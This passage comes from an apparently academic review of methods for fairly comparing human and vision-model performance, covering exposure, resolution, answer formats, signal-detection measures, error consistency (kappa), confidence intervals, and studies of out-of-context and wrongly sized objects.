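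| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 11% | 16% | 89% |

The last column is much higher because it counts everyone who did better than chance, however slightly. With 48 labels and 48 patterns, a person guessing at random will match the network once on average, so anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing. Half of those who matched it exactly once counted too. Dujmović and colleagues point out that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network under this rule. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half or more of the patterns.

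The rule is still a reasonable test of whether people do better than chance, and they clearly did. Some of the patterns the network labelled as objects do resemble those objects. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. A person can say the cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a standard classifier can't make that distinction.

How far people agree with the network depends on which other labels they can choose. Dujmović and colleagues offered 100 people four labels for each of ten of the patterns. For a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have one. People chose the network's labels 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Another 100 people, who got random alternatives, chose the network's labels 49.8% of the time.

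The choice of pictures had a similar effect. Dujmović and colleagues asked people to pick the best and worst of five patterns that a network had put in the same category. Other people agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made patterns of coloured static for two networks, and people agreed with the networks on these only at chance level.

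The experimenters chose the competing labels behind the 28.5% figure by hand to be difficult. Agreement depends on the list of labels, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is the true level. But the network could tell "volcano" from 999 other categories with over 99% confidence, while people could barely tell it from three alternatives. This is strong evidence that the network relied on something in these pictures that people did not use. Restricted answer options explain some of the networks' strange labels, but Dujmović and colleagues are right that they don't explain most of them.

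A test of out-of-context objects can go wrong in the same way. If the choices for an elephant in a living room are "elephant", "volcano", "bagel" and "pretzel", anyone who glimpses something large and grey will pick the elephant. Choices such as "armchair" and "grey curtain" make the test much harder. An experimenter who has to use a list should give people and the model the same one, and include objects that look similar to the correct answer as well as objects that suit the room.

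### Whether limited people still represent people

People rarely have to identify an animal in 63 milliseconds or choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane, so one might object that we can learn nothing about people from errors they make under such limits.

The objection is valid against one use of these results, reporting the time-limited score as the human error rate. Elsayed and colleagues found a picture of a spider that people often took for a snake when it appeared briefly. They consistently describe this as a result about people with limited time, not as evidence that people confuse spiders with snakes in ordinary life. A headline saying that the same picture fools people and machines would leave out the brief viewing time that made the result possible.

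But a limit can also be an experimental treatment. If the same people name an object with unlimited time and miss it at 80 milliseconds, the short exposure is enough to cause the error in humans. This does not establish that a model makes the error for a similar reason. Funke and colleagues make the same distinction between a mechanism that is sufficient for a result and one that is necessary.

Experimenters can now often test whether a restriction caused a model's failure by removing it. A vision-language model, for example, can write "an abstract pattern of grey bars" instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. If it still writes "crossword puzzle" when any answer is allowed, the restricted list was not the cause. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone had to restrict people's answers because they couldn't remove the network's restriction. For models that accept instructions and write text, removing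 the restriction is usually better, because people can then take the test under conditions in which they normally see things.

### Exposure, resolution and eye movements

The right **exposure time** depends on the claim. A capacity claim calls for unlimited viewing, since a short glimpse could hide what people can do. A brief exposure followed by a mask suits claims about the first stages of vision, and it can also bring people's scores below 100% so that differences show. The mask's length may matter less than its presence, since Kang and colleagues found no difference between masks of 100 and 200 milliseconds. They also checked how long the pictures stayed on participants' own screens, and the median for an intended 80 milliseconds was 83.9. Researchers can therefore run brief exposures online if they record the timing.

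**Resolution** can put either people or models at a disadvantage. Kang and colleagues used a test called V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs. Its creators reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' study got only 60.6% right, even when they saw the question first, had unlimited time and chose between only two options. The pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide on the screen, and some details were probably too small to see. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 models that process the picture and question together answered correctly, but at most two of five people did in any viewing condition. Any lead that models had over people on this task would mostly reflect the size of the pictures.

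The remedy for people is to let them zoom. Models can also be at a disadvantage, because software often shrinks a photograph before the model processes it. If the software reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a cup that was 80 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide. People who view the original would see the cup in sixteen times as many pixels. The experimenter should find out what size the model receives and either crop the picture to fit or show people the reduced version.

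**Eye movements** matter mainly when the picture is shown briefly, because people then have no time to look directly at an object near the edge, so it stays blurred for them but not for the model. An experimenter who needs short exposures should put the expected and unexpected objects in the same positions, so that the blur affects both equally.

### Instructions, practice and examples

People who read the question before seeing the picture know where to look or what to look for. In a study by Kang and colleagues, showing the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points when people had unlimited time, but by only 1.8 points when they saw the picture briefly. The researchers recommend showing the question first and allowing unlimited time as the standard human condition, because vision-language models normally receive the question with the picture.

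Naming an unexpected object in the question, as in "Is there an elephant?", removes the surprise for both people and the model. "What is the object inside the red outline?" shows where to look without naming the object. The experimenter should use the same wording for both and pilot it on both, since either can answer a different question from the one intended.

Practice is harder to match. Funke and colleagues trained a network on many computer-drawn examples to tell closed outlines from open ones. It scored 99.95% on new drawings of the same kind, compared with 88% for people. But when the lines changed colour, the network fell almost to chance, while people scored about 91% when the lines were white instead of black. The first result alone would have suggested that the network was better at recognising closed shapes, but it had also had far more practice with that style of drawing.

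Lack of experience can also make a network look incapable. Firestone cited judging whether two shapes are the same as a difference that survived fair testing. Small networks failed at this even after a million training images, while people needed only a few examples. Funke and colleagues then found that a larger network, already trained on ordinary photographs, could learn the task from 28,000 images. With only 1,000, it did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about position. They argue that this comparison is also unfair, because people have a lifetime of visual experience before they take the test.

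So at least part of the difference came from the networks' size and earlier training, which the original comparison had not ruled out. Firestone mentions the newer result in a footnote and calls the method inefficient. It may be, but saying that networks learn slowly is a much weaker claim than saying they lack the ability.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) tried to equalise experience by using nonsense objects that nobody had seen before. They showed 134 people five examples from each of five classes, then one example from a new class, and asked them to sort further objects. They also kept blurred reminders on the screen, because people can't store examples perfectly as a program can.

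On the easier trials, people correctly sorted 94.6% of objects from the old classes and 95.8% from the new one. The program's accuracy fell from 92.7% on the old classes to 54.4% on the new one. Cowley and colleagues attribute this drop to how the program handled unequal numbers of examples. It compared each object with its stored examples, and it had five for each old class but only one for the new class. A different comparison rule might have removed much of the gap, so the result may not show that people are better at learning from one example. The researchers also cannot rule out that people matched the objects directly to the blurred reminders.

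If people get worked examples before a test of unusual scenes, the model should get the same ones in its prompt. The examples should show only ordinary scenes, because an out-of-place object would prepare both for more. People who see several misplaced objects during the test will also start looking for others. The experimenter can make the odd pictures rare for each person and check whether people made more errors on the first ones than on the later ones.

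### Free naming or a fixed list

The number of answer options affects both human and model accuracy. When Kang and colleagues switched from two options to the two to five used in the original tests, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points for people and by 18 to 26 for models. A model's score on a two-option test is therefore not comparable with a human score on a four-option test.

Free naming avoids hints and is usually the better test of whether someone has recognised an out-of-context object, but a scorer then has to decide whether "horn" counts as "trombone". A fixed list avoids that decision but helps anyone who can eliminate the other choices. In either format, both people and models should be able to answer "I can't tell", so that a failure to recognise the object can be distinguished from a confident mistake.

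### Participants and incentives

Many human scores come from very few people, or from an unknown number. Cowley and colleagues cite a well-known claim that a classifier outperformed humans on ImageNet, which was based on one person's score. They recommend recruiting many people from outside the research team, running a small pilot first, and reporting how much participants differ.

The claim determines which people to test. A comparison with radiologists needs radiologists, while a claim about people in general needs a varied group of adults with normal or corrected eyesight. Recruiting enough people may be impractical for a few expert tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers who give no human score to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or unfeasible. It asks those who do give one to state the number of participants, their qualifications,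 how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

People also get tired and bored. Some online platforms pay by the task, so a participant who clicks quickly earns more per hour than one who looks carefully. Cowley and colleagues used pilot participants' speed to set a rate of roughly $15 an hour. About a tenth of their trials were very easy or were attention checks. A small bonus for correct answers would also encourage care. In a test of unexpected objects, the attention checks must not contain anything odd.

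Removing careless participants raises the human score. This is fair if the claim is about what people are capable of, but unfair if it is about how well people do a job and those who do it are sometimes careless too.

### Settings that only models have

Current vision-language models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The length of this chain can't be converted into human viewing time, so a short chain isn't equivalent to a glimpse, or a long one to unlimited viewing. An experimenter can test the model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and report both results. If unexpected context no longer lowers the model's performance at the higher setting, the model can handle such context but needs extra computation to do so.

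Some models can also use tools. A tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture is much like a person leaning closer, so it is reasonable to allow both. A web search or a separate object detector gives the model help that people lack, so a success might be due to that help. However, if the test is meant to support a claim about performance in a job, the model and the people should each have the tools they would have at work.

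Many models give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so the experimenter has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a model names an object correctly on 70% of attempts and its errors are independent. The majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time, and at least one of the five will be right 99.8% of the time. The model's average over attempts, 70%, is comparable with the average score of individual people, but the other two figures are not. If researchers report a majority of five attempts, they should compare it with the majority answer of five people, though one model's attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes more than five different people do.

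### The conditions for one invented study

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether unusual settings impair a vision-language model more than they impair people when both can see the pictures properly. They photograph 60 rooms twice, once with an object that belongs there and once with one that doesn't, such as a trombone in a kitchen sink. Each object appears in both a usual and an unusual room. Every participant sees all 60 rooms but only six of the unusual versions, so 300 people provide 30 answers for each unusual picture.

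| Condition | People | Model | Difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | File 1,000 pixels wide, with zoom | Same file, after checking that the software doesn't shrink it | Participants' screens vary |
| Time | Unlimited, no mask | Lowest and highest reasoning settings | No common unit of time |
| Tools | Zoom only | Crop and enlarge only | The model may use its tool more or less often than people zoom |
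| Question | "What is the object inside the red outline?", shown before the picture | Same words, sent with the picture | None intended |
| Practice | Two ordinary rooms with correct answers | Same two examples in the prompt | Years of seeing for people, and unknown training pictures for the model |
| Answer | Typed name or "I can't tell" | Same | People may make typing errors |
| Order | Random, with six unusual pictures among 60 | New session for each picture | People may begin to expect odd objects, so the researcher also reports the first one separately |
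| Incentive | $15 an hour and a small bonus for each correct answer | None | People can get tired |
| Who takes part | 300 adults with normal or corrected eyesight, none from the research team | One named version of one model | The result covers no other model |
| Repeats | One answer per person for each picture | 30 attempts per picture, averaged | Attempts by one model differ less than people do |

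## Scoring failures on both sides

After people and a model have answered questions about the same pictures, the experimenter has to score the answers. Counting only misses gives a good score to an observer who reports odd objects everywhere.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the question is "Does anything in this room not belong there?" If something doesn't belong, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If everything belongs, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. Sensitivity ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) combine the hit rate $H$ and the false alarm rate $F$ in different ways:

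$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

As before, $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. When misses and false alarms are equally common, $c$ is zero. It is positive for an observer who leans towards "no" and negative for one who leans towards "yes".

In an invented test, a person and a model each judge 100 rooms with an odd object and 100 without:

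| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.76 |
| Model | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both miss 30 objects, but the model is much less sensitive. The person misses objects largely out of caution. If they became readier to say "yes" until $c$ was zero, without seeing any better, they would miss about 10 objects and raise about 10 false alarms. For the model to miss only 10, it would have to raise about 59. (These predictions assume that the evidence for an odd object follows normal curves of equal width in both kinds of room.)

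If the experimenter had shown only the rooms with an odd object, the person and the model would have looked the same. The usual inattentional blindness experiment has this problem because everyone gets the unexpected object. The experiment with orange and green shapes included a group without one, and the experiment's hit rate of 71% and false alarm rate of 7% give a $d'$ of about 2.0 and a $c$ of about 0.45. Equally sensitive people with no bias would have had 84% hits and 16% false alarms, again assuming that seeing comes in degrees.

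The pictures without the odd object should otherwise match the ones that have it, for example by showing the same kitchen with an empty sink. If the question names an object, there should be separate false alarm rates for names that suit the scene and names that don't, as in the scene experiments. A false alarm rate of zero causes a technical problem because $z(0)$ is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which turns 0 false alarms in 100 rooms into a rate of about 0.5%.

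### Context cost

The context effect is accuracy on the expected versions of a set of pictures minus accuracy on the unexpected versions. Accuracy on the unexpected versions alone can make a model seem more easily confused by odd scenes than it is. If a model names 75% of misplaced objects and 76% of the same objects in their usual places, the misplacement explains little of its 25% error rate.

One human score is sometimes enough to limit how far human accuracy could have dropped. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) compared eight models on normal images and on images that contradict common sense. The closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, were about 30% less accurate on the odd images. People scored 96% on the odd images, so even if they scored 100% on the normal ones, their accuracy dropped by at most about 4 percentage points.

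That same limit can make people look less affected than they are. When people score close to 100% on ordinary pictures, they have few errors to begin with, and a large relative increase in errors takes only a few points off their score. Here is another invented pair:

| | Usual scene | Unusual scene | Drop in points | Odds of a correct answer | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 96% | 3 | From 99 to 1 down to 24 to 1 | 1.42 |
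| Model | 80% | 75% | 5 | From 4 to 1 down to 3 to 1 | 0.29 |

The model loses more points. But people make four times as many errors in the unusual scenes, while the model makes only a quarter more. Log-odds reflect this because they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right scale depends on the claim. A railway should count in percentage points, since five more missed objects in a hundred are worse than three, whatever the starting level. For a claim about how strongly context affects recognition, log-odds are usually better. If the two scales disagree, as they do here, the experimenter should report both rather than claim that one side is more robust.

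Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used log-odds to put different distortions on a common scale. For each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, they took people's average log-odds of a correct answer, subtracted the average for undistorted images, and divided by how much people varied on the undistorted images. An experimenter can then compare models on blurred and noisy images that are equally hard for people, even though blur and noise have no common unit. They left the most extreme distortions out of their comparison with models because people could only guess at those images.

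Log-odds can exaggerate small differences near 100%. With 100 pictures, one extra error lowers a score from 99% to 98% but roughly halves the odds. Log-odds also don't correct for guessing, so 50% on a two-choice question looks like partial success, even though random guessing would average the same score. It is better to choose pictures and questions on which neither side scores close to 100% or to chance.

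### Deriving error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and lose the same amount of it to unexpected context, but fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their failures overlap. Two accurate observers will both be right on most pictures, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce.

Let two observers answer the same $n$ questions, with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. They agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on a share $p_1p_2$ of the questions and both wrong on a share $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so the expected agreement is

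$$A_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{obs}} - A_{\text{exp}}}{1 - A_{\text{exp}}}$$

Take two observers who each get 80 of 100 pictures right and who agree on 80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

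Each observer gets 20 pictures wrong, and 10 of those pictures are the same for both. κ would be zero if they shared about four errors, as unrelated observers would, 1 if they shared all 20, and −0.25 if they shared none.

The raw agreement of 80% means little without the correction. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never fail on the same one.

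Whether a κ of 0.375 is high depends on how consistent people are with each other. If two people typically reach 0.4 on these pictures, the model's failures resemble a person's almost as closely as another person's do, but if two people typically reach 0.8, the resemblance is much weaker by comparison. The experimenter therefore has to show the same pictures to several people and calculate κ for every pair of them.

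κ is also hard to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 50. Even if the person also gets all of the model's 50 right, the two agree on only 60 pictures, and κ can't exceed 0.2. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so part of the gap between person–person and model–person consistency can come from this limit.

κ also doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person calls the elephant a curtain and a model calls it a chair, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers give the same wrong label when both fail. Among some images with very low contrast, people and models largely failed on the same ones but gave different wrong answers.

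### How consistent models are with people

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, measured by κ, as a way to compare people with networks. One of its tests used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted the shape as the correct answer. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a κ of only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, did no better at 0.066, and AlexNet, from 2012, reached 0.080.

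The networks were far more consistent with each other than with people. CORnet-S, whose design is based on the brain, and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, so the brain-based design made almost no difference to which images the network got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The networks were also less accurate than people on these images, which limits how high their κ with people could go. But their low κ with people doesn't come from noise in the networks' answers, because noise would also have lowered their κ with each other.

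The 2021 study was much larger, with 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of distorted or stylised images. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, though people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. People's errors still resembled each other more than they resembled the models' errors. A model's accuracy predicted almost perfectly how consistent its errors were with people's on five sets, which included sketches and silhouettes, but more accurate models were no more consistent with people on the other 12. Models trained on far more images also tended to fail more like people.

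Some of the remaining gap comes from how sharp the images are. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images given to a version of CLIP, without retraining it. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, roughly halving the gap to the consistency between people. The eye and the early visual system also lose fine detail when an image appears briefly. A low κ can therefore reflect a mismatch in viewing conditions rather than a different way of recognising objects.

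High accuracy does not guarantee a high κ in newer models either. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions unlikely to occur in models' training data, such as rebuilding a photograph out of tiny unrelated pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, but κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4.

Some recent chat models do reach the human level on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles. Ten people had taken the same test for an earlier study, with an average accuracy of 72% and an average κ between them of 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and four of these also reached or passed 0.489:

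| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 |

The two later versions of Claude Opus were slightly more accurate than version 4.6 but much less consistent with people, so greater accuracy did not bring greater consistency. Silhouettes were also among the images on which models came closest to people in 2021. Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of distortions and found no model that was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other, although they tested older types of model.

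A model might also agree poorly with people because people disagree among themselves. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) checked this in a task with two categories. On items that every participant had put in the same category, four models chose that category only 45% to 55% of the time, about what guessing would give. Disagreement among people therefore did not explain the low agreement, at least in that task.

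### How uncertain error consistency is

Until recently, few researchers reported a margin of error for κ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) calculates one by bootstrapping. The experimenter draws $n$ pictures at random, with replacement, from the $n$ in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval.

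These intervals are wide. By a standard approximation, the κ of 0.375 from 100 pictures in the example above has an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.60. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. When they reanalysed the 2021 data, people were clearly more consistent with each other than with models, but the intervals of models next to each other in the ranking all overlapped. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer and keeping accuracy at about 75%, and never above 90%.

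By that standard, 80 silhouettes are far too few to rank chat models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value of 0.489, so its lead over people may be chance. Values for pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a different ten people could have produced a noticeably different human value.

Klein and colleagues also interpret κ as a rate of copying between two observers with the same accuracy. If one observer copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some share of the questions and responds independently on the rest, κ equals that share. The observers in the example behave as if one had copied the other's result on 37.5% of the pictures.

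### People, pictures and repeated runs

A miss rate needs an interval as well. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ people, a common choice is Wilson's interval, with $k = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{k^2}{n}}$$

Of 24 radiologists, 20 missed the gorilla, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of 64% to 93% for their miss rate. Model miss rates of 70% and 90% on an added object would therefore both be compatible with the radiologists' rate.

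Running a model more often narrows its interval, but that interval may not measure the same thing as the radiologists' interval. If a model misses the gorilla in 830 of 1,000 runs on one scan, the interval of 81% to 85% describes how often this model fails on this scan with this prompt. The 24 radiologists differ in training, eyesight and habits, so their interval provides some evidence about radiologists in general. A thousand runs of one model provide no evidence about other models, just as a thousand answers from one radiologist would provide little evidence about the profession.

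Repeated runs can't replace more pictures. Suppose a model answers 30 times on each of 60 pictures and is right 70% of the time. If an experimenter treats these as 1,800 independent answers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, the other 29 runs add no information, and the margin for pictures of this kind is about 12 points. Most models fall in between. The experimenter should average the runs for each picture first, then calculate the margin from the 60 averages.

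A claim about people and pictures in general has to account for variation in both. Athreya and Malladi resampled only the pictures and treated the ten people as fixed, so their intervals don't show how much the results would change with other people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used a two-factor bootstrap, which accounts for two sources of variation at once. A test of unusual scenes should use this method with people and pictures as the two factors. To compare how much unusual contexts lower a model's score and people's scores, the experimenter should recalculate both drops in each resample and take the interval of their difference, because a hard picture can lower both scores together.

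The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the gap between human and model scores and on how many answers each person can give. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave three people and six models 85 visual tasks, such as counting connected shapes. The people scored 94%, 97% and 98%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 11%. Three people are too few to show how much people's scores vary, but testing more people would be very unlikely to close a gap that large.

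Geirhos and colleagues defend testing a few people on many images in a well-controlled laboratory. That design works for measuring error consistency, which needs many answers from each observer, but not for inattentional blindness, because each person can be surprised only once.

### Scoring answers in people's and models' own words

Athreya and Malladi scored the models' written replies about the silhouettes by taking the first of the 16 permitted names that appeared in each. This rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it would score "Not a bear, but a dog" as "bear".

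They left out replies that contained none of the names, because they took a refusal to show how well a model follows instructions, not what it can recognise. This usually makes little difference, but GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer for six of the 80 silhouettes. Its accuracy was 85% on the other 74 and would be 79% if the six counted as errors. Its κ of 0.493 is so close to the human 0.489 that counting them could also change whether it falls above or below the human value. For a capacity claim, it is reasonable to leave refusals out and report their number. For a job claim, refusals are failures, because a railway needs the program to say what is on the track.

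Human scorers can handle answers that no rule foresaw, such as "some kind of horn" for a trombone. They should agree on how to treat near misses before they see the data, and they shouldn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model. Models often write long, polished sentences that reveal the source, so an assistant can first reduce every answer to the objects it names. Two people should score at least part of the answers independently, and κ can also measure the agreement between their verdicts.

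Language models now do much of this scoring. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade Gemini's own 1,116 answers, then used GPT-5.5 to grade them again. Gemini marked 504 as correct and GPT-5.5 marked 505, and they disagreed on only one answer. Gemini's grading evidently did not favour its own answers, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The check also covered only one model's answers. Experimenters who use a model as a judge should have people score a random sample of both the human and the model answers, including enough answers about misplaced objects. The judge may mark "trombone" as an error where a sink would usually have a tap, unless it is given the correct answer.

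Descriptions of whole scenes are harder to score because there is no single correct answer. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) used an automated score of how similar models' descriptions were to people's, and sorted the models' errors by type. The average similarity was 0.405 for descriptions that failed to detect an object, 0.411 for those that misidentified one and 0.381 for those that invented one. These averages are so close that a score of about 0.4 doesn't show which type of error the model made.

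For unexpected objects, counting these errors separately is more useful. Cowley and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the pattern of false positives and false negatives alongside accuracy. A free description doesn't yield a $d'$, because there is no fixed number of absent objects that the observer could have reported by mistake. The experimenter can instead report how many of the unexpected objects each side mentioned and how many nonexistent objects each side added per picture. Someone has to check the additions against the picture, since a kettle missing from the labels may still be in the picture.

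## People and models tested on the same out-of-context images

COOCo and ORIC mainly measure how well models do on odd pictures. Other researchers have shown people and models the same or nearly the same pictures, and they disagree about whether people or models fail. Their results depend heavily on the model they chose, how long people could look, and the normal pictures they used for comparison.

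### Targets of the wrong size

In the 1982 experiment with line drawings, people had most trouble detecting objects of the wrong size, such as a hydrant larger than a building. *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people still have this trouble when they have time to move their eyes, and whether networks have it too.

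Sixty students each searched 42 computer-drawn scenes. They read the name of a target, such as "toothbrush", had one second to look for it, and then rated on a ten-point scale how sure they were that it had been there. Half the scenes contained the target, and these came in three versions. In the first, the target was its normal size. In the second, it was in the same place but three to four times too large. In the third, the researchers magnified the whole picture, so the target took up as much of the screen as the oversized one but was still the right size for its surroundings. Each student saw seven pictures of each version.

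The students missed enlarged targets about 13 percentage points more often than normal ones, and d′ fell from 2.09 to 1.68. They found the target almost every time in the magnified pictures, where it was also large, so the misses came from the mismatch between the target and its surroundings.

Eye tracking showed that the students missed more of the enlarged targets even when they looked in the right place. When their gaze came within two degrees of the target, they missed 24% of the enlarged targets, compared with 12% of the normal ones. Another 105 people tried to name the 42 enlarged targets on a plain grey background, and for 30 of the targets, more than 80% of people answered correctly. The students' miss rate for those 30 targets was still 29% at the wrong size and 16% at the normal size, so poor drawings don't explain the misses. The difference shrank in the last block of trials, which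 suggests that the students had begun to allow for giant objects.

Eckstein and colleagues then ran three object detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO. The average probability each detector assigned to the target did not fall when the target was too large. The paper's title presents this as a difference between people and deep neural networks, but the tests for people and models were quite different.

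The detectors could detect only 80 kinds of object, and just three of these were among the students' targets. So the detectors were tested on 12 of the students' pictures and 31 that no student saw.

The scores also measure different things. A student's hit rate is the share of targets found, whereas a detector's average probability can stay the same even as it misses more targets. Suppose a detector gives every normal target a probability of 0.6, half the enlarged targets 1.0, and the other half 0.2. The average is 0.6 for both sizes, but with a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses none of the normal targets and half of the enlarged ones.

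The comparison with the detectors leaves out the magnified pictures, which were so informative about people. Enlarging a target gives a detector more pixels, which should help and could cancel out any harm from the target being the wrong size. The result is good evidence that giant targets were less of a problem for these detectors than for the students, but it doesn't establish that the mismatch had no effect on the detectors.

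The detectors had trouble with the opposite case. Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 to "cell phone" for a computer keyboard near a person's hand, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. Sixty other people looked at ten photographs for a second each, with a red box around one object in each photograph. Five of the boxes held the named target and five held something the detector had mistaken for it. People rarely accepted the wrong objects. However, the researchers had picked those five pictures because they fooled the detector, so people were almost bound to do better. The pictures prove that the error occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

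Eckstein and colleagues explain both results by saying that people habitually search for things of the expected size, so they miss giant targets and reject giant lookalikes. The three detectors apparently did not search this way, but other networks may. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* found a large difference between types of network on a simpler search task. Object detectors found the targets almost perfectly however many other items were on the screen, while a network that gives one label per image had limits much like people's.

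### Objects pasted into unsuitable scenes

In an eye-tracking study by Bayat and colleagues, 20 people looked for objects that didn't belong. The researchers also gave the same 124 photographs to two versions of AlexNet. The version that names objects was wrong on 54.8% of the normal pictures and 67.7% of the odd ones. The version that names scenes was wrong on 32.7% and 41.5%.

There were only 62 pictures of each kind, so the result for objects depends on just eight extra errors. AlexNet went from right to wrong on 11 objects and from wrong to right on three. If the odd scenes made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

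The bigger problem is that the people never had to name anything, so nobody knows whether their naming would have suffered too. Bayat and colleagues also compared where people looked with the regions that determined AlexNet's object label. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap fell from 0.475 in normal scenes to 0.397 in odd ones. But people were looking for the odd object and AlexNet was not, so one would expect less overlap in scenes that contained one.

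In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2020), Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman asked people and models to name one marked object in a photograph. People first saw a box marking where the object would be, then saw the photograph for 200 milliseconds and typed a single word. An answer was correct if it matched one that other people had given with unlimited time. The researchers collected 64,000 answers across ten experiments with 80 people each. The models also received the object's location, but chose from a list of 55 categories.

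Without the object's location, a standard classifier scored close to chance, especially on small objects. This is another reason for caution about the AlexNet result, since AlexNet may sometimes have named a different object in the picture.

In one experiment, the researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others, only some of which suited the object. People identified the object correctly 43% of the time, averaged over all conditions. CATNet, a network the researchers designed to process an object and its surroundings separately, scored 44%. Two existing models, DeepLab and YOLO3, scored 39% and 19%.

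*When Pigs Fly* later compared these human scores with several more networks, including its own design, CRTNet, which can rely on the object alone when it can identify the object confidently. The sizes in the table are in degrees of visual angle, and one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

| Size of object | People: original photograph | People: pasted, suitable scene | People: pasted, unsuitable scene | CRTNet: original photograph | CRTNet: pasted, suitable scene | CRTNet: pasted, unsuitable scene |
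|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1° | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 50.2% | 43.9% | 10.6% |
| About 2° | 66.8% | 48.6% | 22.3% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| About 4° | 78.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 51.1% |
| About 8° | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% |

CRTNet named objects in unsuitable scenes more accurately than people did at every size, but its accuracy fell more between suitable and unsuitable scenes. It dropped by 21 to 40 percentage points, compared with 12 to 27 for people. CRTNet's drop was also larger on the log-odds scale at every size, so its higher starting scores don't explain the difference.

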